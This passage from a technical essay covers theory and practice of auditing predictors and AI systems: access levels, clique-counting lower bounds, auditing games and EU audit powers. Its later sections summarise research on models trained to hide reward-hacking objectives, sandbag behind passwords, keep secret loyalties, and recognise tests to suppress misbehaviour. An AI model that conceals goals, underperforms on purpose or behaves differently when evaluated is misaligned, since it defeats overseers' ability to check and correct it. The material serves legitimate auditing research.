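Collina and colleagues prove that, given enough cases, the parties agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of them. With ε and δ both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, far too many for a doctor to go through. If the parties exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100. These are worst-case limits, and the example needed only three messages. The number of rounds is limited because further disagreement improves accuracy, and accuracy can improve only so far.

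An algorithm can make any model conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to, but the doctor has to meet the condition herself. This requires much less than perfect rationality, since she doesn't have to consider the whole conversation. But if both parties give their probabilities to the nearest tenth, each round has 121 possible pairs of numbers, and she has to be right on average for every pair that comes up. With three possible treatments there are only nine pairs, so the condition is much easier to check and probably easier to meet.

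Agreement doesn't guarantee that the parties have combined what they know. In the sex-and-age example, suppose the model sees only a patient's sex and the doctor sees only the age group. Both say 0.5 and agree immediately, although together they could predict every outcome. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that rules this out. Whenever some model that uses both parties' information beats a constant forecast, a model that uses only one party's information must also beat it, at least slightly. The protocol also requires more of the person, whose forecasts for each pair of messages must be as accurate as those of the best model in some class that uses only her information.

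### Verifiers who make mistakes

Formal theories of debate treat the human's answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human mistakes in checking. In its protocol, a person asks a language model for details of its argument and checks them one at a time, rejecting the claim at the first failed check and accepting it after enough passes.

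Suppose a check passes a false claim with probability at most q when she carries it out correctly, and she does so with probability at least c. The claim then passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

These limits multiply over successive checks, whatever strategy the language model uses. But a true claim also has to survive every check. If the model always responds adequately, a true claim has a probability of at least c^k of surviving k checks.

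One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a conference schedule that should have no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 20 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If one requirement fails and she never makes mistakes, she needs 59 checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%. If she is right 98% of the time, she needs 60 checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is only 30%. She would do better to check all 20 requirements once. Random checks are efficient only when a false claim fails many of them, which is much the same restriction as stability.

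Splitting up a task can still help when a false claim is likely to fail each check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a matrix product with the same total effort. The first is to multiply the matrices by hand, which they assume a person does correctly 94% of the time. This gives a false acceptance rate of 6.2%, above their target of 5%. The second is to do five quick randomised checks, each of which, done correctly, exposes a wrong product at least half the time. This lowers the rate to 3.3% and still accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time. However, the reliabilities are assumptions, and the direct method also meets the target if its assumed mental load is halved. Their experiments tested only language models, not people.

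Human errors could also undermine debate. If people wrongly reject each correct step with 1% probability, independently, they will reject at least one step in 63% of correct arguments with 100 essential steps. An estimator trained on their answers would learn to rate these arguments as less likely to be correct, and a prover could get more reward by denying their true conclusions. These errors would hardly affect a conclusion that rests on a clear majority of many pieces of evidence.

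Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, which helps if the judges make different mistakes but doesn't correct mistakes that most people share. These may include belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. An estimator that predicts human answers well will predict these shared mistakes too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such systematic human errors as an open problem.

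## What the checker may see of the model

In a debate, the judge can settle a hard question because two AI systems do most of the reasoning. A checker can get similar help from the model it is inspecting. For example, a medical board that can't work out a patient's chance of survival can use the model's estimates for that patient and others in a test that would otherwise require too much computation.

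Access to the predictor only helps checkers with limited computing power, because it can't raise the largest advantage that any test could have. For a given predictor, every test amounts to a rule that turns a case and an outcome into 0 or 1, whatever else the test sees. The maximum advantage is therefore still the average distance between the predictor and Nature's probabilities, and the best rule needs no access if its circuit can be as large as necessary. A test with s gates that makes q queries to a predictor with S gates can be replaced by a test without access that has s + q × S gates, because the larger test can contain q copies of the predictor. A person or a weaker model is usually too small to contain even one copy, so for them a query can replace a lot of computation.

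### The size of predictor at each level

For each access level, Dwork and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size a predictor needs to pass, however complicated Nature is. In the table, s is the number of gates in a test, q is the number of queries the test makes, and d is the number of bits that describe a case.

| Access | Tests | Predictor size |
|---|---|---|
| None, or sample access | s gates | O(s/ε²) |
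| Oracle access | s gates and q queries | s × q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | Size polynomial in d and in the length of the code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

All three bounds come from the procedure that corrects a predictor until it passes. With oracle or code access, the tests need the finished predictor, which doesn't exist until it has passed them. Dwork and colleagues avoid this circularity by running each test on the current draft. If no test detects an error, the draft is the finished predictor. If one does, the correction brings the draft closer to Nature's probabilities by at least as much as before, so the limit on the number of corrections still holds.

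The difference lies in the size of each correction, which contains two copies of the failed test. With sample access, these need no extra copies of the draft. With oracle access, each copy of the test can query q other cases, and each query needs its own copy of the draft. The new predictor therefore contains 2q copies of the old one for the queries and another for the old prediction. Apart from a few gates for arithmetic, its size after t + 1 corrections is

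Sₜ₊₁ = 2s + (2q + 1) × Sₜ

For tests with 1,000 gates, starting from a predictor that gives everyone 0.5, the sizes are:

| Corrections | Sample access | Two queries | Ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 44,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 62,000 | 926,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1.6 million | 408 million |
| 25 | 50,000 | about 10²⁰ | about 10³⁵ |

The last row gives the worst case for ε = 0.1. The procedure may stop much earlier, but if it doesn't, nobody could build the predictor for even two queries per test.

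With code access, the predictor's size depends on how much the tests can compute as the code gets longer. If a test's size grows only with the square root of the code's length, a predictor of about s/ε⁴ gates is enough. If a test can run the code q times, the bound resembles the one for q queries, with extra factors for encoding and decoding the circuit. If a test's size can grow as the square of the code's length, each correction roughly squares the size of the predictor, so five corrections can turn 1,000 gates into about 10⁹⁶ gates. The enormous bound for code access is therefore due as much to the tests' computing power as to what they can see of the model. Dwork and Tankala found supersimulators in this bound.

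### Queries made before seeing the case

A board might run the program on invented patients before it opens any files, and make no queries afterwards. Dwork and colleagues prove that these early queries give no stronger guarantee than sample access if the class contains every circuit up to a given size. Suppose the board summarises what it has learned in notes of a fixed length. For each possible set of notes, the class contains a test with those notes built in. A predictor that passes the whole class therefore passes the board's test, whatever the notes contain.

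The notes may still help a real board choose its tests, since it can run only a few. But a guarantee for a whole class of circuits becomes stronger only if the tests' queries can depend on the case, for example by changing one laboratory value in the file and running the program again.

### A chain of harder and harder cases

Dwork and colleagues show that, under plausible assumptions, the rapid growth with oracle access is largely unavoidable, whatever the procedure. They construct a Nature for which any predictor that passes a few quick tests has to carry out a long computation.

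Their main example is about counting cliques. A k-clique is a set of k points in a network that are all linked to one another, such as four people who all know each other. Each case is a network with n points and a clique size, and Nature's outcome is a fact about the number of cliques of that size. It is simplest at first to imagine that the outcome is the number itself.

The test counts triangles (3-cliques) directly and outputs 1 if the outcome is correct. Real outcomes are always correct, so a predictor fails if its simulated outcomes are often wrong.

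The next test uses the predictor because counting 4-cliques directly would take longer. For each point, the test takes the network of that point's neighbours and queries the predictor for the number of triangles in it. Each of these triangles forms a 4-clique with the point. Adding up the answers counts every 4-clique four times, so the test divides the total by four and compares the result with the outcome. For example, if five people all know each other, each has four neighbours, who form four triangles. The total is 20, so there are five 4-cliques.

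The test for 5-cliques uses the predictor's answers about 4-cliques in the same way, and so on up to the largest size. If a predictor passes the triangle test, the 4-clique test can rely on its answers about triangles, so the predictor can pass the 4-clique test only by also counting 4-cliques correctly. Dwork and colleagues repeat this argument to show that a predictor that passes every test must be able to count the largest cliques. Yet each test makes only about n queries and takes about n³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

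The full proof must handle two complications. First, outcomes must be 0 or 1, so each case also selects some of the binary digits of the count at random, and the outcome indicates whether an odd number of them are 1s. Enough of these answers reveal the whole count. Second, a predictor that passes a test may still be wrong about a few cases, and a test that makes n queries would soon query one of them. Goldreich and Rothblum's method for counting cliques replaces a question about a particular network with questions about randomly generated ones, and recovers the right answer as long as the predictor is right about most of these. Errors therefore don't accumulate along the chain. If the predictor's rounded answers are right for 94% of cases at one clique size, the next test is reliable enough to force at least 94% accuracy at the next size.

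With cliques up to size k, the theorem needs a tolerance of 1/(100k), which allows errors in about 1% of the cases at each size. Fischer notes in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) that the fastest known method of counting k-cliques in ordinary networks takes about n^(3k/4) steps when k is a multiple of three. In a network of 1,000 points with cliques up to size 12, each test takes about 10⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With sample access, a predictor of about 10¹⁵ gates could pass every test of that size. With oracle access, the predictor has to count 12-cliques, which takes about 10²⁷ steps by the fastest known method. A checker without queries would also need about 10²⁷ steps to verify such an outcome directly, so in this example queries help the checker as much as a 10¹⁸-fold increase in computing power.

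If the known methods are the best possible, passing these tests is about as hard as reproducing Nature exactly. For other Natures, the required predictor size could still be far below the upper bound. The lower bound shows that the exponent in the predictor's size must sometimes grow in proportion to 1/ε, while in the upper bound it grows in proportion to 1/ε².

### Clique counting after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

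The argument assumes that counting k-cliques takes at least about n^(αk) steps for some fixed α above zero, even with random coin tosses. When Dwork and colleagues published it in 2020, an important reason to believe this assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the hypothesis that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Earlier researchers had proved that ETH would be false if k-cliques could be found in a number of steps whose exponent grew more slowly than k.

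Fischer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since refuted ETH independently. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) reports that they take 2^O(n/√log n) steps when the number of conditions is proportional to n. For a million variables, √log n is only about 4.5. The separate hypothesis that counting the solutions also takes exponential time may not be a safe replacement for ETH, since Fischer describes Anthropic's algorithm as one that rewrites a count.

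The refutation removes this support for the clique assumption but doesn't refute the assumption. A fast method for cliques would have given a fast method for 3-SAT, but a fast method for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily give one for cliques. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) discusses cliques that take one point from each of k rows of k points. One could encode this problem as a formula and run the new algorithms on it, but nobody knows whether that gives a comparable speed-up in general. The paper also mentions a proposal by Szeider to keep the old limit on such algorithms as a separate hypothesis.

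A weaker form of ETH may also be enough. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it still plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below one. If so, the usual way of turning a formula into a network would still rule out a general method that counts k-cliques in n^(k^0.9) steps.

Other hardness hypotheses were refuted at about the same time. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), refuted several, including one about cliques whose link weights must add up to zero. Fischer refuted another, about networks in which each link joins three or more points. Both results lower the exponent for counting or finding cliques, but it remains proportional to k. Another argument for the hardness of cliques comes from the conjecture that finding k numbers in a list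 that add up to zero takes about n^(k/2) steps, with k/2 rounded up. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted this for k = 3 but could not improve on the known algorithms for larger k.

The main conclusion is that a predictor's size can't always be a fixed polynomial in the size of the tests and 1/ε. This needs even less than the assumption, only that the exponent for counting k-cliques grows without limit as k increases, however slowly. If the exponent were bounded, clique counting would be close to fixed-parameter tractable, which most researchers in parameterised complexity consider very unlikely. The results of autumn 2026 therefore weaken the case for the exact lower bound much more than the case for a difference between oracle access and sample access.

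### A lower bound from memory

Dwork and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't use cliques. It assumes that BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one. This is a weaker assumption, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT don't cast doubt on it because they are still far from polynomial time.

The proof uses a problem from Trevisan and Vadhan with the same two properties as clique counting. Harder cases reduce to easier ones, and questions about particular cases reduce to questions about random ones. The chain of reductions now gets longer as the description of a case grows. At the top of the chain, the problem is so hard that no polynomial-time predictor can pass all the tests, even though there are only polynomially many tests and each runs in polynomial time.

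The milder assumption leads to a weaker result in other respects. Nature's outcomes may take exponential time to compute, rather than the polynomial time they take with cliques up to a fixed size. The tolerance also has to shrink as cases get longer, because each stage of the chain makes up a smaller share of the cases. With cliques, the tolerance can stay fixed as the networks grow.

### The argument for query access

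Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the algorithms they inspect, because querying allows much stronger tests than past predictions alone, with the same computing power. They present this as a scientific basis for the political demand for such access to algorithms that predict risk, such as those courts use.

The theorem supports this claim about what queries can do, but it doesn't show how often they do it. The clique tests work because an exact rule links each network to smaller ones, and the test designer knows the rule. Nobody has such a rule for calculating one patient's chance of survival from the chances of patients with simpler cases. If the cases have no such links, or if the checker doesn't know them, queries may add little to sample access.

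Doctors do have looser expectations. A board might believe that a more advanced tumour never improves a patient's chances, and check the program's predictions against this belief by changing the stage in its queries. If the two conflict, knowing so may be useful, but either could be wrong. Under OI, the conflict counts against the program only if it helps a test distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones.

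The lower bound also applies only at strict tolerances. For cliques up to size 6, which take about n^4.5 steps to count by the fastest known method, ε has to be about 0.0017. At a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem doesn't rule out a small predictor that passes every low-compute test with queries. An auditor who looks only for large discrepancies therefore can't use this theorem to show that queries are necessary.

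The same result means that a developer may be unable to offer this guarantee with a reasonable amount of compute, because some Natures have no efficient predictor that satisfies OI against low-compute tests that can query it. A model that fails could still be as good as anyone can feasibly build. Whoever sets the standard then has to accept a larger tolerance, allow fewer queries or drop some of the tests.

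Code access is also limited because an auditor can have the code without understanding it. The formal guarantee covers every test in the class, including tests that analyse the code in ways nobody has thought of, but an auditor has to find a useful one. Even deciding whether any possible patient would receive a prediction above 0.9 can be as hard as deciding whether a complicated logical formula can be satisfied, and no efficient general method is known for that. Results from cryptography also show that a developer can sometimes plant behaviour in a model that an auditor can't detect by inspecting its code.

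## Black-box and white-box audits of AI systems

In a black-box audit, the auditor can query an AI system but sees only its outputs. In a white-box audit, she can also look inside it, for example at its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These two kinds of audit roughly match the upper two of the four access levels:

| Access level | What a real auditor has | What the medical board could do |
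|---|---|---|
| None | Historical records | Compare real outcomes with simulated ones that the developer supplies |
| Sample | Records with logged outputs | Compare past estimates with what happened |
| Oracle | Queries through an API, an interface for other people's software | Request an estimate for an invented patient |
| Code | Weights and source code | Run the program, take it apart and alter a copy |

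Black-box and white-box access to a language model correspond only loosely to formal oracle access and code access. A formal oracle returns a probability, but a language model's API often returns only one answer drawn at random. An auditor may need about 2,400 answers to the same prompt to estimate, within two percentage points, how often the model gives a certain kind of answer. If the model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Source code alone does not amount to formal code access, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights.

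### What the levels leave out

Real auditors may also ask for a model's activations, the right to fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose), its training data, and the developer's internal documents. None of these has its own formal level of access.

An auditor with the weights and enough hardware can compute the activations and fine-tune the model herself. A company can also provide activations or fine-tuning on its own machines without sharing the weights, so an auditor may be able to fine-tune a model that she can't copy.

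Nobody can reliably recover training data or the developer's documents from a model's weights. An auditor with access to them might learn that the developer rewarded flattering answers, or that its staff saw a failure and couldn't fix it. Like queries made before seeing a case, such facts add little to a guarantee against every circuit of a given size, but they can help a real auditor choose her tests.

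### The case for white-box access and the replies

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries. With white-box access, an auditor can use the weights to calculate how small changes to an input would change the output, and so search for inputs that cause failures. The auditor can also inspect activations, which may reveal information missing from the model's answers, and fine-tune the model, which may bring out an ability it doesn't display when asked. Fine-tuning can also repair faults, as retraining did for the face classifier.

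The theory only partly supports this argument. Dwork and colleagues' lower bound shows a gap between querying a model and seeing only its past predictions, which supports giving auditors API access rather than just logs. It doesn't show that access to the weights adds anything beyond queries.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Queries work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and provide concrete evidence about the system itself. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access.

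Security is one reason for caution about white-box access, since every outsider with a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reported two incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information but treated both as near misses. The incidents show that auditors attract attackers, which is a good reason to let auditors work on the developer's machines but a weaker reason to deny them white-box access.

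Deep audits also take a lot of staff time. Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that METR's assessment of one company took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks. Whether the extra access is worth the effort depends on what auditors can do with it, which several experiments have tested.

### Auditing games

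In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another group, which doesn't know the flaw, tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result fits the case for deeper access, but only one team lacked that access. Because the other teams had both the weights and the data, it's also unclear which made the difference.

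Auditors did worse in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team trained five models. Two sandbagged, meaning that they hid their real ability by performing below it on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

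The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They judged only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three benign ones. The black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the benign models' odd habits also triggered them.

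In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored a sandbagging model's full performance. But this training sometimes improved benign models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The auditors judged two of the five models correctly in this phase, which is still worse than chance.

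Fine-tuning was therefore much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removal may be enough for someone who needs to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform without being trained to, and that a game with one team of auditors can't provide reliable detection rates.

An auditor's prior knowledge can matter as much as her access to the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to secretly serve the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. Black-box methods failed to detect this loyalty until the auditors knew who the principal was, and even then detection improved only modestly. With that knowledge, an automated auditor held 20 conversations with each model and brought out loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of cases, but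 a small model without the training also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. Auditors might have found the principal's name in training data or internal documents, but undirected queries did not reveal it.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times with different tools. They gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught the behaviour with either example conversations or documents that described it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Combining these options produced 56 models.

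The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
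| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box techniques in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. For models with the stronger training, these tools lowered it by about 3.5 points. When a model had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

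Some large effects don't show up in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when users discussed specific laws. Ordinary chat exposed this in one of 16 investigations. A tool that splits activations into recognisable features exposed it in eight, and another that describes activations in words exposed it in 14. But two of the black-box techniques with a helper exposed it in 15.

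These results are evidence against the view that white-box access is always better, but they also depend on how well the auditor used its tools. In two thirds of the investigations where the agent could have continued raw text without a helper, it never did so. In other investigations, honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable auditor might use the same tools better.

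The most useful techniques in the experiment are also only loosely "black-box". Beginning the model's answer for it, or making it write the user's side of a conversation, requires control over the prompt format that an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. An auditor who asks only for "API access" might not be able to use these techniques.

### Classifiers with identical behaviour

Some faults don't show in outputs. Suppose two programs give the same survival estimate for every patient a hospital treats. One relies on the shape of the tumour, and the other relies on which scanner took the picture, because the hospital has always sent its most serious cases to the same machine. The second program will fail when the hospital rearranges its scanners, but until then every test that uses only files, outcomes and predictions has the same advantage against both.

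Queries can distinguish these programs if the board thinks of changing the scanner in a file. Queries help less when people can't judge the answers. For example, one classifier might label statements by whether they are true, and another by whether well-informed people would believe them. The two disagree only where well-informed people are wrong, so an auditor who found a disagreement would not know which classifier to trust.

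Access to the code doesn't make outcome indistinguishability sensitive to the difference either. A test that reads the second program's code and outputs 1 if it finds the scanner rule would output 1 on both real and simulated outcomes, so its advantage would be zero. The guarantee concerns whether the predictions fit the outcomes on the sampled cases, and for now both programs' predictions fit equally well. An auditor who objects to the scanner rule needs both a test of the model's answers and a standard for how the model should reach them.

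Researchers have shown in a simple case how such an audit could work. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62% of the time. To detect the problem without the balanced set, they split the network's activations into features and examined the 67 that most affected its answers. They judged that 55 of these concerned gender. Switching off those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 89%, and then retraining the last layer on the original biographies raised it to 93%, the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

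This worked because people can recognise a feature for female pronouns and know that it shouldn't matter. But a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to experts" might be as hard to tell apart as the two classifiers that use them.

### When a model recognises a test

All the guarantees so far assume that the audited cases come from the same distribution as the cases the model will handle in use. This assumption can fail if the population changes, or if the model detects audits and behaves differently during them.

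A program could predict the true survival rates, 0.8 for group one and 0.4 for group two, when a file shows signs of an audit, and 0.6 for everyone otherwise. During the audit, its predictions would be identical to an honest program's, so every test would have an advantage of zero, whatever its size. In use, the best test would have an advantage of 0.2.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points to growing evidence that capable models can recognise when they are being tested and suppress misbehaviour, so finding no failures is no longer strong evidence of safety. This undermines one advantage that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* attributes to black-box audits, that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice.

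*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* proposes training probes to predict from a model's activations whether it is under evaluation or in real use. If the probes keep succeeding, the model has information that it could use to behave differently. This is a warning sign but not proof of misconduct, because the model may not act on that information. A probe could also succeed by detecting only differences in length or topic between test prompts and real ones.

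Logged outputs have an advantage over queries. If an auditor chooses cases at random from past use, the model answered them before anyone had selected them, so it couldn't have treated them differently from the rest. An audit with sample access can therefore satisfy the assumption that the model behaves the same when audited, which an audit with oracle access breaks. But logs exist only after release, they may contain private conversations, and a rare, disastrous act would appear in them too late to prevent it.

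### What European auditors may demand

The European Commission's *Article 92* page, with the text of the EU's AI Act as of 27 July 2026, describes the main legal power to inspect general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code, so the law allows auditors to do more than query the model.

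Article 92 doesn't mention activations or fine-tuning by name, but the draft rules for implementing it were more specific. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, access could include model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and modify it. Permission to modify would presumably cover fine-tuning, which worked best in the sandbagging game.

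These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's availability and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes these as requests for information, which are a milder step than an evaluation. Staffing may limit audits more than the law does, since Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the whole evaluation unit has 36 people. If every audit needed as many staff as METR's, the unit could run about 14 at a time, with no one left for other work.

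### What companies allow

Companies also grant access voluntarily, on terms that vary widely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, along with the raw reasoning the models write before answering. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

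In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels because readers of an audit need to know the terms under which it was conducted. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor.

In the deepest recent audit, a team spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions.

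METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. No test of one model's outputs could have established this, because it concerns the company's research and not a predictor. METR drew on the same access in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

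Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made. But Bot Mutiny reports that the missing evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, and that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, which gives any auditor in its position a reason to hold back criticism.

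A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee can question METR's published reasoning but can't repeat its analysis.

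## What each class of tests certifies

The same prediction can satisfy one class of checkers and badly fail another, so we learn little from a program passing its audit unless we know which tests it passed. An example with just one program and four possible worlds shows how much the classes differ.

### One prediction, four Natures

Suppose a patient's file records 100 yes-or-no attributes, all independent and evenly split, and a program gives every patient a 0.5 chance of survival. Nature might decide who survives in any of these ways:

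- One attribute: a patient survives exactly when the tumour has not spread, which the file records.
- Parity: a patient survives exactly when an even number of the 100 attributes are "yes". The sex-and-age example was the same rule with two attributes.
- Secret key: a pseudorandom function decides. This is a fast function of the file and a secret 128-bit key, and without the key no efficient computation can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses.
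- Random table: Nature once tossed a coin for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible files and has used the results ever since. Patients who will die also have a slight tremor, which a doctor can see but the file omits.

The program is off by 0.5 for every patient in all four cases, and its squared loss is always 0.25. The loss would also be 0.25 if Nature tossed a fresh coin for each patient and the program were exactly right. As Gopalan and Hu point out, a large loss can't show whether Nature is random or just too complicated for the models at hand. The checkers do better, but unevenly:

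| Checker | One attribute | Parity | Secret key | Random table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named groups, one for each value of each attribute | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Ridge regression on the attributes | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| All circuits of up to a million gates | Catches | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| An efficient auditor that searches past cases | Catches | Catches if it tries parities | Misses | Misses |
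| The doctor | Catches if she compares patients by spread | Misses | Misses | Catches |

In the one-attribute world, the test "no spread and survives" outputs 1 on half of the real cases and a quarter of the simulated ones, which is an advantage of 0.25. Under parity, even a group that fixes 99 of the attributes has a survival rate of one half, so no list of such groups helps to distinguish real cases from simulated ones. The regression gives every attribute a weight of zero for the same reason.

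A circuit needs only a few hundred gates to compute the parity of 100 attributes, so the circuit class contains a test that detects the program with an advantage of 0.5, the largest possible. An auditor can find this test even without knowing which attributes count towards the parity. Each patient supplies one linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than 100 patients are usually enough to determine which ones do. Regressions and greedy trees don't use this method, and a little randomness in the outcomes would make it fail.

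The circuits fail on the random table because there are too few of them. A million-gate circuit can store only a tiny part of a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, and by a standard counting argument, every such circuit has an advantage below one in a billion on almost every such table. The information is in the file, but nobody can feasibly extract it. Dwork and colleagues mention this possibility as well as the possibility that the file lacks the information altogether. The doctor looks for the tremor, and her test has an advantage of 0.5. If the tremor were a correct indicator for only 90% of patients, the advantage would still be 0.4.

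### The circuit that nobody can find

In the secret-key world, the program passes the efficient auditor's test but fails against the circuit class. A circuit with the correct key built in can compute each patient's outcome from the file and output 1 if it matches the recorded outcome. This happens every time for real outcomes and half the time for simulated ones. Ordinary ciphers need far fewer than a million gates, so the class includes this circuit.

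No efficient auditor can find the circuit, or any other test with a noticeable advantage. If one could, we could run it on outcomes of unknown origin and check the test it found on new patients. The test would have an advantage there if the outcomes came from the keyed function, but not if they were coin tosses. This procedure would therefore distinguish the function from coin tosses, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out.

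The two verdicts are consistent because the test and the key are chosen in a different order in each. Pseudorandomness concerns an auditor chosen before the key, and every such auditor fails for almost every key. With the circuit class, the program must pass every test in the class after Nature has chosen the key, and one of those circuits contains that key.

The obstacle is computation rather than data, because an auditor that tries the keys one at a time has 2¹²⁸ of them to test. About 150 outcomes are enough to rule out every wrong key. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, prove that a predictor can be trained to pass any finite collection of tests with a number of cases that grows as log(number of tests)/ε². For one test per key and ε = 0.1, that is about 9,000 cases, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

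### The certificates in words

| Checker | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| Named groups | In every listed group, the average prediction is close to the survival rate (or, for multicalibration, it is close at each predicted value). |
| Ridge regression | The pattern that this regression found in past errors does not predict errors on new patients. |
| All circuits of size s | Nothing that anyone could compute from the file with s gates separates real from simulated outcomes by more than ε. |
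| An efficient auditor | This search, with this much data and time, found no test that held up on new patients. |
| The doctor | What she noticed about these patients did not help her to separate real from simulated outcomes. |

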